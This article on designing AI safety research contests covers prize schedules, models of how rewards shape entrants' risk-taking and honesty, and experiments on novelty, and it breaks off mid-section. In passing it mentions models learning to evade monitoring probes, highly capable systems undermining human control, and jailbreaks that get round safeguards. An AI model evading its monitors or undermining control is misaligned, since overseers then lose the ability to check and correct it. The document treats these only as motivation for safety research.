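# Designing AI safety research contests that reward careful work over long shots

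## Research contests and what safety funders want from them

In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to predict the behaviour of AI systems, ran a contest with the competition platform AIcrowd. Entrants wrote programs that estimate a neural network's average output from its weights (the numbers that define it), within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. AIcrowd listed prizes of $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 for the three best scores, and another $20,000 for the entry whose ideas did the most to advance ARC's research.

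A research contest rewards people or teams for research results, by rank or by a stated standard, rather than for hours worked. Its prize schedule lists what each rank earns. Work stops at a deadline, and judges then compare the entries against a standard, which may be a number or a panel's opinion. In ARC's contest, a grading program ranked the entries by accuracy, while ARC's staff chose the winner of the ideas prize at their own discretion. For the final ranking, the program ran each team's chosen entry on new networks. This is a held-out test, which uses data or models that entrants could not see while preparing their entries. Prizes can also be something other than money. Stanford AIMS's *Predictive AI Evaluation Competition* offered its top teams a workshop presentation and named authorship on a paper.

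AI safety research aims to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because the systems act against their developers' intentions. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center says it wants better estimates because it would like to know whether a highly capable system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Such a system may not be fooled by a test that imitates that situation. Other safety problems are easier to measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) points to public benchmarks for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). It contrasts these with tasks that people find hard to supervise, where flawed human judgement can let a researcher's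 errors pass.

The results a contest can ask for divide in the same way. ARC asked for a method that a program could score. A contest might instead ask for a counterexample to a published claim, which a specialist can usually check line by line, for a test that other researchers will use, or for an argument. Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* invites benchmarks, predictions and proposed norms for how AI systems should treat one another, and all of them compete for the same three prizes. The first prize is $20,000, and the deadline is in May 2027. The judges will have to rank benchmarks against norms, which no grading program can do.

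### Tournaments, races, threshold prizes and grants

ARC's contest is a tournament, in which the best entries at the deadline win, however good or bad they are. A race pays only the first entrant to succeed, even if others later succeed independently. The Millennium Prize Problems, for example, offer $1 million for the first accepted solution to each of seven mathematical questions. A threshold prize goes to every entry that meets a fixed standard, and the organiser keeps the money if none does.

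Real contests mix these forms. In the AI Cyber Challenge, which the US defence research agency DARPA ran for software that finds and repairs security flaws, teams competed on total points, but later submissions earned fewer points. According to *SoK* (2026), a study of the competition's design, an immediate submission earned full points and a last-minute one earned half. The ARC Prize, a contest in general reasoning with no connection to the Alignment Research Center, combines a tournament with a threshold. In 2025 ARC Prize reported that its grand prize remained unclaimed although 1,455 teams had submitted 15,154 entries, the best of which scored 24%. According to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026), four teams passed the 85% threshold a year later and shared a $150,000 bonus pool. Sharing a pool brings back some of the rivalry that a threshold prize removes, because each additional winner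 reduces everyone's payment.

Unlike all of these, a grant pays the researcher before the work is done. The funder decides based on a plan and a track record, and the researcher keeps the money if the project fails. The UK's AI Security Institute chose 20 projects this way for seed grants of up to £200,000, according to its *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced*.

Retroactive prizes, at the other extreme, reward finished work once its value can be seen. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) describes two rounds, of $27,000 and $48,000, for about two dozen researchers who study how to build AI systems that accept correction. Harms alone chose the winners. An unexpected prize cannot have influenced the work it rewards, and Harms hopes to make the awards regular and predictable so that researchers will aim for later ones.

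### The case for prizes over grants, and against

The main attraction of a prize is that the funder does not have to guess who will succeed. Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, argues that applicants often know things about their own prospects that they cannot credibly show a grant-maker. With a prize, the funder can wait and pay for work that proves valuable. Prizes suit problems where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as with a mathematical proof. Delaney therefore favours them for technology that verifies what a data centre is computing, and thinks they are a poor fit for AI policy, where recognising a good idea is harder than having one. He is also pessimistic about prizes for alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, because he doubts that anyone can yet specify a solution in enough detail to write the rules.

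Paying later may also save money. Delaney suggests that a philanthropist with high investment returns could get more than twice the value by keeping the money invested until someone wins. A commenter on the essay objected that this works only if the funder expects higher returns than the entrants do, because an entrant who could double £1 million in a year has no reason to prefer £2 million next year to £1 million now. Entrants must also finance their own work, which shuts out people without savings and people who dislike risk, so Delaney would combine prizes with grants.

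Contests also discourage sharing. An entrant who publishes a useful tool or a failed approach before the deadline helps rival teams, so several teams may repeat the same intermediate work. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share them. He also warns that if a large prize has badly written criteria, entrants will follow the wording of the rules without serving their purpose. A panel of experts can look beyond the wording, but judging takes up their time, and entrants may learn to write what the panel likes.

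A short 2022 study by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, compared very large alignment prizes with salaries. It argued that a salary buys close to full-time work, while a prize may buy ten hours of optional attention. The author guessed that a reasonably well-run prize might attract about 175,000 research hours, one fortieth of the 7 million that the study credits to the Millennium Prize Problems. That works out to about $5,700 an hour for a $1 billion prize and $570 for a $100 million prize. These figures are guesses based on roughly 16 hours of research, so they indicate little more than orders of magnitude. The author's expectation that the smaller prize would draw nearly as many submissions is more useful. In a comment on the forum copy of Delaney's essay, posted as OscarD (2026), Austin similarly argued that people who like prizes overrate the pot of money and underrate the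 work of finding entrants and giving them fast feedback.

### Best entry or every entry

A contest's rules can affect how much risk entrants take, how much effort they make, which approach they choose, and how honestly they report their results. Effort includes the work of producing a result and care, which is the work of checking whether the result is true.

In the first phase of ARC's contest, the best methods tended to be variations on sampling, which means running the network on many random inputs and averaging the results. ARC had hoped for "mechanistic" methods, which calculate the answer from the weights without sampling. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* explains that the organisers made the second-phase networks four times wider and half as deep so that one family of mechanistic methods would be more competitive.

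Whether a funder should encourage safe or risky projects depends on how it will use the entries. Suppose that each of ten entrants can choose a safe project, which is certain to be worth 5 units to the funder, or a risky one, which has a one in ten chance of being worth 50 and is otherwise worth nothing. Both are worth 5 on average, but the risky project's possible results are more widely dispersed. If the funder uses only the best entry, ten safe projects yield 5, while ten independent risky projects yield about 33 on average, because the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If the funder needs every entry to work, the worst entry sets the value of the whole, so the safe projects still yield 5 and the risky ones practically nothing. If the funder simply adds up the entries, it can expect 50 in either case.

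Fang, Ke and colleagues (2024) prove the general result in *Winning ways* (Lemma 3). They compare two contests in which entrants' results are independent and have the same average, but are more dispersed in one. More dispersion is better if the benefit is convex in each entrant's performance, meaning that each further improvement is worth at least as much as the one before. Less dispersion is better if the benefit is concave, meaning that each further improvement is worth no more than the one before, so a shortfall hurts at least as much as an equal gain helps. Their examples of convex benefit include a poetry competition that publishes only the best few poems and a race in which society gains only from the fastest innovation. Their example of concave benefit is money management for clients who dislike risk. For research contests with a convex benefit, they recommend concentrating the reward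 on the best performer, which produces the widest dispersion in their model of risk-taking.

The independence of the entries matters a great deal. If all ten entrants in the example tried the same risky idea, and so succeeded or failed together, the best of ten would be worth only 5 on average, the same as a single attempt. It matters less that the risky and safe projects have equal averages. If a success were worth 8 instead of 50, each risky project would average 0.8, far below the safe project's 5, but the best of ten independent attempts would still average 5.2.

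The funder must also be able to tell which entries to discard. ARC can, because it runs every program on new networks, and the rules in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* require winners to release their code under an open-source licence. Poor entries do ARC little harm, but they do more harm to a funder who builds a suite of safety tests out of all the accepted entries. If each of 20 accepted tests independently has a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all 20 are sound is only 36%.

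In safety work, a false result that people trust can do more harm than a missing one. A developer who has no evidence that a safeguard works can restrict access, monitor the system or delay its release. A developer with false evidence may drop those precautions, and researchers may stop working on a problem that looks solved. Let B be the benefit of acting on a true assurance, L the loss from acting on a false one, and p the probability that the assurance is true. Acting on it is worthwhile only if pB is greater than (1 − p)L, which means that p must exceed L/(B + L). The funder therefore needs more than 50% confidence when the loss equals the benefit, and more than 95% when the loss is twenty times the benefit. First Proof (2026), a test of AI systems on research mathematics, introduced negative scores for similar reasons, making a wrong answer worse than none.

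That level of confidence is hard to reach. In *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, reported on evaluations that use a fraction of the computing power of real deployment, monitoring probes that a model learns to evade, and benchmarks graded by experts whom the models have already surpassed.

A funder could react by paying only for safe, minor work. That has a downside too, but it is harder to see because nobody can point to a discovery that was never made. Some safety problems may not be solvable through small improvements. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the hope of estimating how often a model would fail catastrophically without having observed any such failure. Somewhat better sampling would not achieve this. If a failure occurs once in a billion runs, a test of a million runs has about one chance in a thousand of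 containing it.

### Long shots and overclaims

A funder can want entrants to attempt a wide range of projects and also want very few errors in the claims it accepts. These aims conflict mainly when the funder confuses long shots with overclaims. A long shot is a project that will probably fail but has a small chance of a large success. An overclaim is a report that states more than its evidence supports, whether intentionally or by mistake.

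ARC's research is a reasonable example of a long shot. The organisation calls it a "bet" to start from random networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training. Along the way, it conjectured that for any computation with random inputs, some mechanistic estimator strictly outperforms sampling. The squared error of an average of n random samples shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the sum of these errors over n grows without limit. The conjecture was that a better estimator could keep this sum finite. In December 2026, *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reported estimators that do so for several classes of problem, and a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the general conjecture. This honest report of a failed conjecture is useful to others working on the problem, who now know that such estimators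 do not exist in every case.

A complaint from the first phase of ARC's contest shows what an overclaim might look like. The grader ran each entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones. One competitor, marius_binner, noticed in *Phase 1 final evaluation question* that another team's entry used exactly the same amount of computation on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, and wondered whether it was overfitted to the public set. This is a rival's suspicion, not a finding by the organisers. If it were correct, the public score would overstate how well the method works on other networks. Yet the project itself would carry little risk of failure, since tuning a program to known cases is almost certain to work.

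A rule against failure would therefore have missed the suspected overclaim and deterred the honest long shot. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) instead focused on how entrants reported their work. It asked them to hedge or label as guesswork any explanation they were seriously unsure of, such as one that a language model had supplied and nobody had validated. It warned that judges might skip an entry if they noticed dubious claims without hedges. When an entrant asked how to submit a write-up, the organisers replied that negative results were welcome in it.

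## Risk-taking: how prizes shape the gambles entrants make

The prize schedule influences how much risk entrants take, a choice they make before deciding how firmly to word their results. A researcher with three months to spend on a contest could refine a method that already works or attempt something that will probably fail. If only first place pays and refinement usually earns a middle rank, the researcher gives up very little by attempting the long shot.

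Fang and colleagues build a model on this intuition. Their contest has n identical entrants, each with average performance μ. Each entrant chooses a distribution of performance, meaning a set of possible scores and the probability of each. Any distribution is allowed if its average is μ and no score is negative. With an average of 1, for example, an entrant could score 1 for certain, or could take a one in ten chance of scoring 10 and otherwise score 0. Chance then determines each entrant's score independently, and the organiser awards the prizes by rank. Entrants want as much prize money as possible on average, and they face no added penalty for taking risks. The model rules out negative scores because an entrant could otherwise make a very high score almost certain by accepting a tiny chance of an enormous negative one.

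In this model, performance is whatever determines the ranking. Fang and colleagues mention law schools that fudge the data they report to a ranking as an example of risk-taking. The model therefore covers both long shots and overclaims, so a wider spread of scores doesn't necessarily mean a wider spread of scientific value.

### Why the expected prize follows a straight line

An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no entrant can gain by changing only their own. If only the winner earns anything, ten entrants all playing safe is not an equilibrium. Suppose each scores exactly 1 and a random draw breaks the tie, giving each a one in ten chance of winning. One entrant could instead take a gamble that scores 1.01 with 99% probability and 0 otherwise, and so win 99% of the time. A similar gamble works wherever rivals bunch together on one score, so in equilibrium the scores spread out over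 a range that starts at 0.

Let P(x) be the expected prize of an entrant who scores x, given how rivals behave. If P curves upwards between two scores, an entrant who planned to score in the middle would do better to gamble between the two, because the gamble has the same average score but a higher expected prize. If P curves downwards, an entrant who was gambling between the two scores would do better to aim for the middle. As entrants change strategy, they alter how many rivals a given score beats, which changes P. The gains from switching disappear only when P is a straight line over the whole range of scores in use.

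The line runs from the last-place prize at a score of 0 to the first-place prize at the highest score entrants use. It passes through the average prize at the average score μ, because identical entrants win equal amounts on average and, on a straight line, the expected prize is the prize at the expected score.

Take ten entrants with an average of 1 and a single prize of 1. Then P(0) = 0 and P(1) = 1/10, so P(x) = x/10 and the highest possible score is 10. An entrant who scores x wins only if all nine rivals score less. Writing F(x) for the probability that one rival scores less than x, this happens with probability F(x)⁹. So F(x)⁹ = x/10, which rearranges to x = 10F(x)⁹. Since an entrant's position in the distribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the equilibrium score is

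X = 10U⁹,

where U is a random number drawn evenly from 0 to 1.

Now suppose that the organiser splits the same money equally among all but the last entrant. An entrant wins 1/9 unless all nine rivals do better, so (1/9)(1 − (1 − F(x))⁹) = x/10, and

X = (10/9)(1 − (1 − U)⁹).

With five equal prizes, an entrant wins 1/5 by beating at least five of the nine rivals. The score is then twice the probability of at least five successes in nine independent trials, each with success probability U.

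### Ten entrants under three prize schedules

The total prize money and the average score are the same in every row of this table.

| Prize schedule | Standard deviation | Entries below half the average | Expected best | Expected fifth-best | Expected worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 2.06 | 72% | 5.26 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Five equal prizes | 0.81 | 39% | 1.98 | 1.17 | 0.02 |
| Equal prizes for all but the last | 0.23 | 6% | 1.11 | 1.10 | 0.53 |

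Under winner-take-all, the median score is only about 0.02, so half of the entries are practically worthless, but the best entry is on average nearly five times as good as under the all-but-last schedule. Both happen because the average score is held at 1, so an entrant can have a chance of scoring 8 or 9 only by accepting a high probability of scoring almost nothing. The ten scores add up to 10 on average under any schedule, and with a single prize the best entry accounts for more than half of that total.

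When only the last entrant goes unpaid, nearly everyone aims slightly above the average and accepts a small chance of a very low score. With five prizes, scores cluster near 0 and near 2. Prizes depend only on finishing in the upper half of the field, so a score just below the cut-off earns no more than a score of zero.

These figures support Fang and colleagues' advice to concentrate the reward on the best performer when only the best entry counts. A funder who needs every entry to work should pay everyone but the last. For goals between these extremes, *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests* (Nutz and Zhang, 2021) works out which prize schedule maximises the expected score at a chosen rank. For the fifth-best of ten entries, the best schedule pays seven entrants equally. The paper's formula gives an expected fifth-best score of 1.26 with seven prizes, against 1.17 with five. Five prizes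 allow scores of up to 2 instead of 1.43, but more entries collapse, and the fifth-best is more often one of them. A funder who wants five usable safety tests from ten teams would therefore do slightly better to reward more than five.

The figure of 5.26 needs some caution because it assumes a project could turn out ten times better than average. Some research problems have a ceiling. For example, a program that estimates a network's output perfectly cannot improve further. Fang and colleagues think it plausible that their results on dispersion would still hold if performance had an upper limit, but they have not proved it.

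Whether entrants who dislike risk gamble less may depend on the prize schedule. Nutz and Zhang point out that one can replace each prize with its subjective value to the entrants and then analyse the contest as before. If money matters less to people the more they have, a graded schedule works as though it were flatter, and entrants gamble less. Winner-take-all has only two outcomes, so every entrant still maximises the chance of winning. Risk-averse researchers may stay away from such a contest, but in this model those who enter take the same risks as anyone else.

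### Consolation money and extra entrants

Fang and colleagues show that moving money from the top prize to the bottom can increase risk-taking, although an organiser might expect the opposite. Entrants receive at least the last prize whatever happens, so their choices depend only on how much more each rank pays, which they call the prize's "real gain". An equal participation fee for everyone therefore has no effect on risk-taking.

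In one example, four entrants compete for prizes of 1, 2, 3 and 4, from last place to first. The organiser moves 3/4 from the first prize to the last, which makes the prizes 1.75, 2, 3 and 3.25. Although the prizes are now more equal, entrants take more risk. With an average score of 1, the equilibrium standard deviation of scores rises from 0.58 to 0.64. An entrant's real gain is the amount by which their prize exceeds the last-place prize, and these gains change from 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 0, 0.25, 1.25 and 1.5. The two lowest ranks' share of the total gain therefore falls from a sixth to a twelfth. Last place now pays almost as much as third, so entrants have less reason to avoid it.

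Cutting only the last-place prize generally reduces risk-taking. Cutting the second-lowest prize to the same level raises it again, because an entrant in danger of finishing second-last then loses nothing by finishing last. Organizers who want steadier work should therefore make last place pay distinctly less than any other rank, instead of spreading the penalty across the bottom half.

Adding entrants while keeping the same prizes also increases risk-taking, because a merely good score becomes less likely to win. For a single prize and n entrants, the equilibrium score generalises to X = nUⁿ⁻¹. Going from ten entrants to twenty raises the standard deviation of scores from 2.06 to 3.04 and the share of entries scoring below half the average from 72% to 82%. The expected best score rises from 5.26 to 10.26. It would have risen only to 6.90 if the twenty entrants had kept to the gambles suited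 to a field of ten, so most of the improvement comes from bolder gambles and the rest from having more entries.

These numbers are hard to believe for very large contests. With one prize and 1,455 entrants, the number of teams in the 2025 ARC Prize, the formula predicts that more than 99% of entries fall below half the average. The model leaves out reasons entrants have to submit something respectable, since real entrants differ in ability and many take part to learn or to be seen.

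### Older models and the halfway rule

The earlier paper *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests* (Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler, 2004) reached a simpler conclusion, that entrants should prefer more risk when fewer than half the field will win and less risk when more than half will. In this kind of model, an entrant can widen or narrow a symmetric distribution of scores but cannot change its shape. Widening it raises the chances of a high score and a low score equally. If the score needed to win is above the middle of the distribution, the extra chance of a high score helps, and the extra chance of a low score does no harm because the entrant would probably have lost anyway. If the score needed is below the middle, widening the distribution reduces the entrant's chance of winning.

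The two approaches have different implications for an organiser with ten entrants and equal prizes. Under the halfway rule, entrants take the greatest possible risk whether there is one winner or four, but no risk if there are six. In Fang and colleagues' model, each additional prize reduces risk somewhat, and the only change at the halfway point is that distributions go from having a long upper tail to having a long lower one.

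Which model fits depends on what entrants can change. Someone who adjusts how noisy a trading strategy is may face a nearly symmetric choice. But when a researcher chooses between a routine improvement and a long shot, the long shot's possible results are lopsided, so the more flexible model seems the better guide for research contests, even though researchers can't freely choose the distribution of their results.

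### Gambling from behind

In the models so far, entrants choose their gamble once. In a contest that lasts months, they learn how their work is going and can change course. Seel and Strack introduced a model in which the value of each project moves up and down at random and its owner decides when to stop. A project ends if its value reaches zero, and entrants see only their own progress. Nutz and Zhang extend the model to several prizes.

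If the value tends neither to rise nor to fall, this is mathematically the same problem as choosing a distribution with a fixed average, and it has the same equilibrium. If continuing to gamble loses value on average, a single prize lowers the average score, because entrants continue for longer than they would under a more equal schedule of prizes. Seel and Strack found that even a slight downward tendency can cause large losses. Nutz and Zhang confirm this and show that more equal prizes reduce the losses. They also prove that winner-take-all still gives the highest expected score for the best entry, however poor the gambles are on average. A funder who cares only about the best entry should therefore accept a lot of waste, provided that bad entries are easy to recognise and discard.

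Entrants who can see their rivals' progress have a further reason to gamble. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, conclude that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position, such as after a poor earlier round, and minimise it in a strong one. An intermediate position can call for intermediate variability.

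In *Hail Mary Pass*, Liu (2023) models two rivals who pay a running cost to stay in a contest. At every moment, each can choose steady progress or a risky move, and whoever is ahead has a constant chance per unit of time of achieving the success that ends the contest. Liu finds that the follower takes the risky move for as long as they stay in, even if its average return is far worse than that of steady progress. If the follower played safe, the leader could play safe too, the gap would never close, and the follower would be paying to stay in a contest they could not win. Once the gap becomes too large, the follower drops out.

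The leader's behaviour depends on the risky move's average return. If that return is no better than steady progress, the leader plays safe. If it is much better, both rivals always gamble. If it is only somewhat better, the leader plays safe with a narrow lead and starts to gamble when the follower is close to quitting. At that point a lucky result would end the rivalry, and an unlucky one would still leave the leader well ahead.

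Liu also asks how to divide the prize money so that success comes as soon as possible. Winner-take-all is best only when the budget is too small to keep both rivals in the contest. With a larger budget, the organiser should give the winner only slightly more than the loser, so that neither has a reason to leave. This differs from the advice for a funder who wants the best entry at a deadline, because in Liu's model the benefit of a second competitor is the extra chance of success while both are still working.

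Some experimental evidence suggests that people gamble when they are behind. In *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018) ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and found that underperformers took more risk when they were ranked, and also when they faced tournament pay. This suggests that a public leaderboard in a research contest will lead trailing teams to try riskier methods in the final weeks. A funder looking for one outstanding entry may welcome that, but a funder who needs many dependable entries has a reason to show each team only its own score.

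### Letting students build their own gambles

To test their model, Fang and colleagues recruited 336 students at Wuhan University in early 2023. Each student placed 100 markers on whole numbers from 0 to 50, and each marker gave a 1% chance of scoring that number. A marker on the number k used k points from a budget of 900. A student who used the full budget had an average score of 9, whether they placed every marker on 9 or put most on 0 and the rest on high numbers. The computer then drew a score from each student's distribution and awarded prizes within a fixed group. Students played 20 rounds, and one round chosen at random determined their pay.

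Five of the seven versions had four players, the same total prize money and the same last prize:

| Prizes, from last to first | Predicted standard deviation | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10, 370 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| 10, 30, 90, 270 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| 10, 70, 130, 190 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 10, 100, 140, 150 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10, 130, 130, 130 | 3.4 | 3.8 |

The order is as predicted, although the differences between the second and third rows and between the last two are too small to distinguish from chance. Students took less risk than predicted when the prizes were very unequal. Their distributions also had a shorter upper tail than expected. Under winner-take-all, the coefficient of skewness was 0.40, where the model predicted 1.06. The halfway rule predicted less accurately. In the last row three out of four players win the same prize, so a player restricted to symmetric gambles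 should take no risk, but these students chose distributions with a standard deviation of nearly 4.

The remaining versions varied the number of players. Raising it from two to four while keeping one winner increased the standard deviation from 6.2 to 9.2, as the model predicts. The model also predicts that tripling both the players and the prizes, from one winner out of two to three out of six, would raise the standard deviation from 5.2 to 6.8. But the observed values were 6.2 and 6.0, which do not differ significantly.

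This is good evidence that people understand the incentive within about 90 minutes. It is weaker evidence about researchers, who cannot look up a project's odds or shift small amounts of probability from one score to another. The experimenters also used the budget to fix the average score, so the experiment could not test whether a fixed average is realistic. Field experiments have to measure novelty separately, because it is not the same as a wide spread of scores.

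### When entrants can also change their average

Assuming a fixed average isolates risk, but entrants can also change how hard they work. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) drops the assumption and lets each entrant choose any distribution of performance, each of which takes some effort. In the version for ranked prizes, that effort is Υ(z), where z is the average of γ(x) over the entrant's possible scores x. The function γ gives the difficulty of each score, and Υ rises at least in proportion to z. Whitmeyer proves that more unequal prizes then lead to performance that is both riskier and higher on average.

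The result depends on γ being concave, meaning that each further improvement adds less difficulty than the one before. Competition drives entrants to take on an average difficulty that depends on the total prize money and the number of entrants, but not on how the organiser divides the money. More unequal prizes leave that average unchanged but widen the spread around it. If high scores require relatively little extra difficulty, the gains at the upper end outweigh the losses at the lower end.

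In the ten-entrant example, the effect of a single prize on average performance depends on how cost rises with the score. Suppose each entrant picks a score, at random if they wish, at a cost that depends only on that score. In equilibrium, the expected prize at each score just covers its cost. If the cost rises with the square root of the score, a single prize yields five times the average performance of nine equal prizes. If the cost rises with the square of the score, so that improvements become increasingly hard, the single prize yields about 42% less. The average stays the same only when the cost is proportional to the score, as Fang and colleagues assume.

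A single prize can maximise expected effort even when average performance gets steeply harder to raise. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) shows that this holds under many assumptions about how that difficulty rises, if entrants can make their results more random without extra effort. The effect of a single prize on average performance therefore depends both on how the difficulty rises and on whether taking risks also requires effort.

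In research, it can take time to find a long shot that is as promising on average as the obvious next step. Andersson, Holm and Wengström (2016), in *Grind or Gamble?*, charged participants for taking risks in an experiment with 237 people in Copenhagen, who competed in groups of three. Each person's score was drawn at random from a range that started at −50 to 50, with every value equally likely. They could pay to shift this range upward ("effort") or to extend it equally in both directions ("spread"), by up to 30 points each. Buying x points of either cost x²/20 Danish kroner. The instructions compared effort to moving a cannon forward and spread to lengthening its barrel, which makes both very long and very short shots more likely.

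Each group played five rounds under each of four prize schedules, and the prizes in every schedule totaled 360 kroner. The predictions assume that participants care only about their expected earnings.

| Prizes, from first to last | Effort, predicted | Effort, observed | Spread, predicted | Spread, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360, 0, 0 | 30 | 17.5 | 10 | 5.5 |
| 180, 180, 0 | 18 | 17.1 | 0 | 3.8 |
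| 210, 120, 30 | 18 | 17.3 | 0 | 4.8 |
| 150, 120, 90 | 6 | 13.8 | 0 | 3.9 |

Participants chose a wider spread of outcomes under winner-take-all than under any other schedule, and each difference was statistically significant. But they did not work significantly harder for the single prize than for the two equal prizes or the large steps. Only the flattest schedule reduced effort. In this experiment, concentrating the money on first place therefore increased risk with practically no improvement in the average result.

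Participants also responded much less strongly than predicted. They bought some spread even when it wasted money, though less as they gained experience. Andersson and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Nieken in which about half of the participants still did not choose the riskier option after 27 rounds, although the theory predicted that they would. A change in the prize schedule should therefore shift behaviour in the predicted direction, but by less than the equations imply.

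Participants who bought more effort also tended to buy more spread, with a correlation of 0.29 across all schedules. Andersson and colleagues suggest that a desire to win may explain both. They warn that an organiser who excludes the contestants with the most erratic results may also lose the most productive ones.

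## Novelty: experiments comparing one prize with several

An entry is novel to the extent that it differs from existing work. Novelty often comes with risk, because nobody yet knows how well an untried approach works, but one can occur without the other. Translating a safety test into a language that has no such test produces something new with little chance of failure. A researcher who spends three months running a familiar search method in the hope of finding one rare fault takes a large risk without trying anything new.

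Novelty also differs from quality, which is how well an entry does its job, and from truth, since an original proof can contain a mistake. Experiments on prize schedules have mostly measured novelty and judges' ratings of quality, so they are better evidence of whether a single prize makes people original than of whether it makes them right.

### A weekend contest in Baja California

The best field evidence comes from a software contest that Graff Zivin and Lyons ran in Mexico with the biotechnology company Thermo Fisher Scientific, reported in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021). Entrants had 54 hours, from a Friday evening to midnight on Sunday, to design software that would give small clinics and laboratories access to expensive medical equipment. The 184 people who signed up, mostly students and employees, made up 132 competitors: 93 individuals and 39 teams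 of two or three.

The organisers randomly assigned each unit to one of two prize schedules after registration had closed and people had chosen their teammates, so the schedule could not influence who registered. Half the units competed for a single prize of $15,000, about 79% of a Mexican software developer's annual income. The other half competed for ten prizes: $6,000, $3,000, $1,500, $900 and six of $600. Everyone knew that both schedules existed, but units competed only against others on the same schedule.

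Three judges, drawn at random from a panel of six experts, scored each submission without knowing which prizes its makers had competed for. They gave one to five points each for novelty, functionality, ease of use, range of uses and how well the software addressed the problem. For novelty, one point meant that the solution was already on sale in the target market, and five meant that the judges were almost sure nobody else had thought of anything similar. Because some judges are stricter than others, Graff Zivin and Lyons turned each judge's scores into ranks and averaged the ranks for each submission. In the table below, a higher rank is better. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the schedule had no effect.

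| | Ten prizes | One prize | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units that submitted an entry | 20 of 66 | 22 of 66 | 0.71 |
| Average novelty rank | 2.61 | 3.21 | 0.04 |
| Average overall rank | 2.43 | 2.74 | 0.23 |

Novelty ranked almost 25% higher under the single prize. Neither the overall rank nor any of the other four criteria differed significantly. The single prize did not deter people from submitting, although most entrants in both groups said in a survey that they would have preferred several prizes. According to Graff Zivin and Lyons, even the eventual winner of the $15,000 would have preferred several.

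The experiment had only 42 submissions, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 0.02 to 1.2 rank points, so the true effect could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The result is more credible because novelty was the only one of the five criteria for which Graff Zivin and Lyons had a clear hypothesis in advance. Without that hypothesis, a p-value of 0.04 for the best of five criteria would be weak evidence.

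Fourteen of the 20 teams competing for the single prize submitted something, compared with nine of the 19 teams competing for ten prizes. Individuals submitted slightly less often under the single prize. The difference among teams is not statistically significant on its own and could easily be due to chance. Teams' work tended to rank higher, but the larger number of team entries doesn't seem to explain why the single-prize entries were more novel. The difference in novelty is slightly larger, at 0.69 points, when Graff Zivin and Lyons control for team entry, experience, education and other characteristics.

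They interpret the extra novelty as a sign of risk-taking, but their figures give little direct support for this. If the single prize had made entrants gamble more, as the models of risk-taking predict, the quality of their work should have varied more. The published standard errors imply that it varied less, with a standard deviation of the overall ranks of about 0.70 with one prize and 0.94 with ten. This comparison is weak, since the difference could be due to chance and entrants whose gambles failed may have submitted nothing. Still, the single prize may have led people to more original work without a greater chance of a bad result. People who were more willing to accept risky lotteries in a survey did not respond significantly more to the single prize, although that test had even fewer entries in each group.

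A safety contest differs from this one in several ways. The organisers chose a problem on which people could make reasonable progress in a weekend, and Graff Zivin and Lyons leave open whether their result would hold for harder tasks, or for longer projects in which people can learn from early failures. The rules told entrants that novelty was one of five equally weighted factors, which gave them a direct reason to be original that a contest scored only on accuracy would not. The judges compared entries with products on the market, whereas a research funder would compare them with the literature. The judges also did not have to decide whether any claim was true. Most entries were a basic website or a demonstration of one, which a judge can largely assess by looking at it. An entry in a safety contest might claim that a model never deceives its users, and that claim could be wrong even if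 the entry looked just as finished.

### What happens in the next contest

A funder who plans to hold a contest every year also needs to know how losers will behave in the next one. Hofstetter and colleagues (2017) invited people to enter two successive contests. Half competed for a single prize, and the other half for prizes that went to the top 20, with the same total prize money. In the first contest, the single-prize group produced significantly better ideas. But only 37% of that group entered the second contest, compared with 50% of the group with 20 prizes. People who had won nothing the first time also put in less effort and came up with fewer ideas. In the second contest, the group with 20 prizes produced the better ideas.

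Hofstetter and colleagues found a similar pattern in records of more than 260 contests and 6,000 participants on Atizo, an online platform for collecting ideas. Fewer people dropped out when contests offered more prizes, even though the average prize was smaller. The number of prizes was not randomised, so other differences between the contests may explain part of the pattern.

People might leave because they are disappointed or because they have learned they are unlikely to win. The second kind of departure would be harmless if only people with poor ideas left, but then the single-prize group should have kept its lead. It seems more likely that the contest lost either some good entrants or some effort from those who stayed.

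If the return rates stayed the same, a quarter of the original entrants would enter a third contest with 20 prizes, but only 14% would enter a third contest with one. A company that collects product ideas from the public can replace the people who leave more easily than a funder whose contest requires people who can analyse a neural network's weights. The higher return rate is therefore a substantial argument for offering several prizes in a series of safety contests, and a single weekend contest like the one in Baja California could not have revealed it.

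### Bolder ideas or more work

In an experiment described in *The Trouble With Your Innovation Contests* (MIT Sloan Management Review), Bol, LaViers and Sandvik varied the number of prizes and who judged the ideas. They asked participants for their most creative ideas for making surveys more engaging, and treated creativity as a combination of novelty and usefulness.

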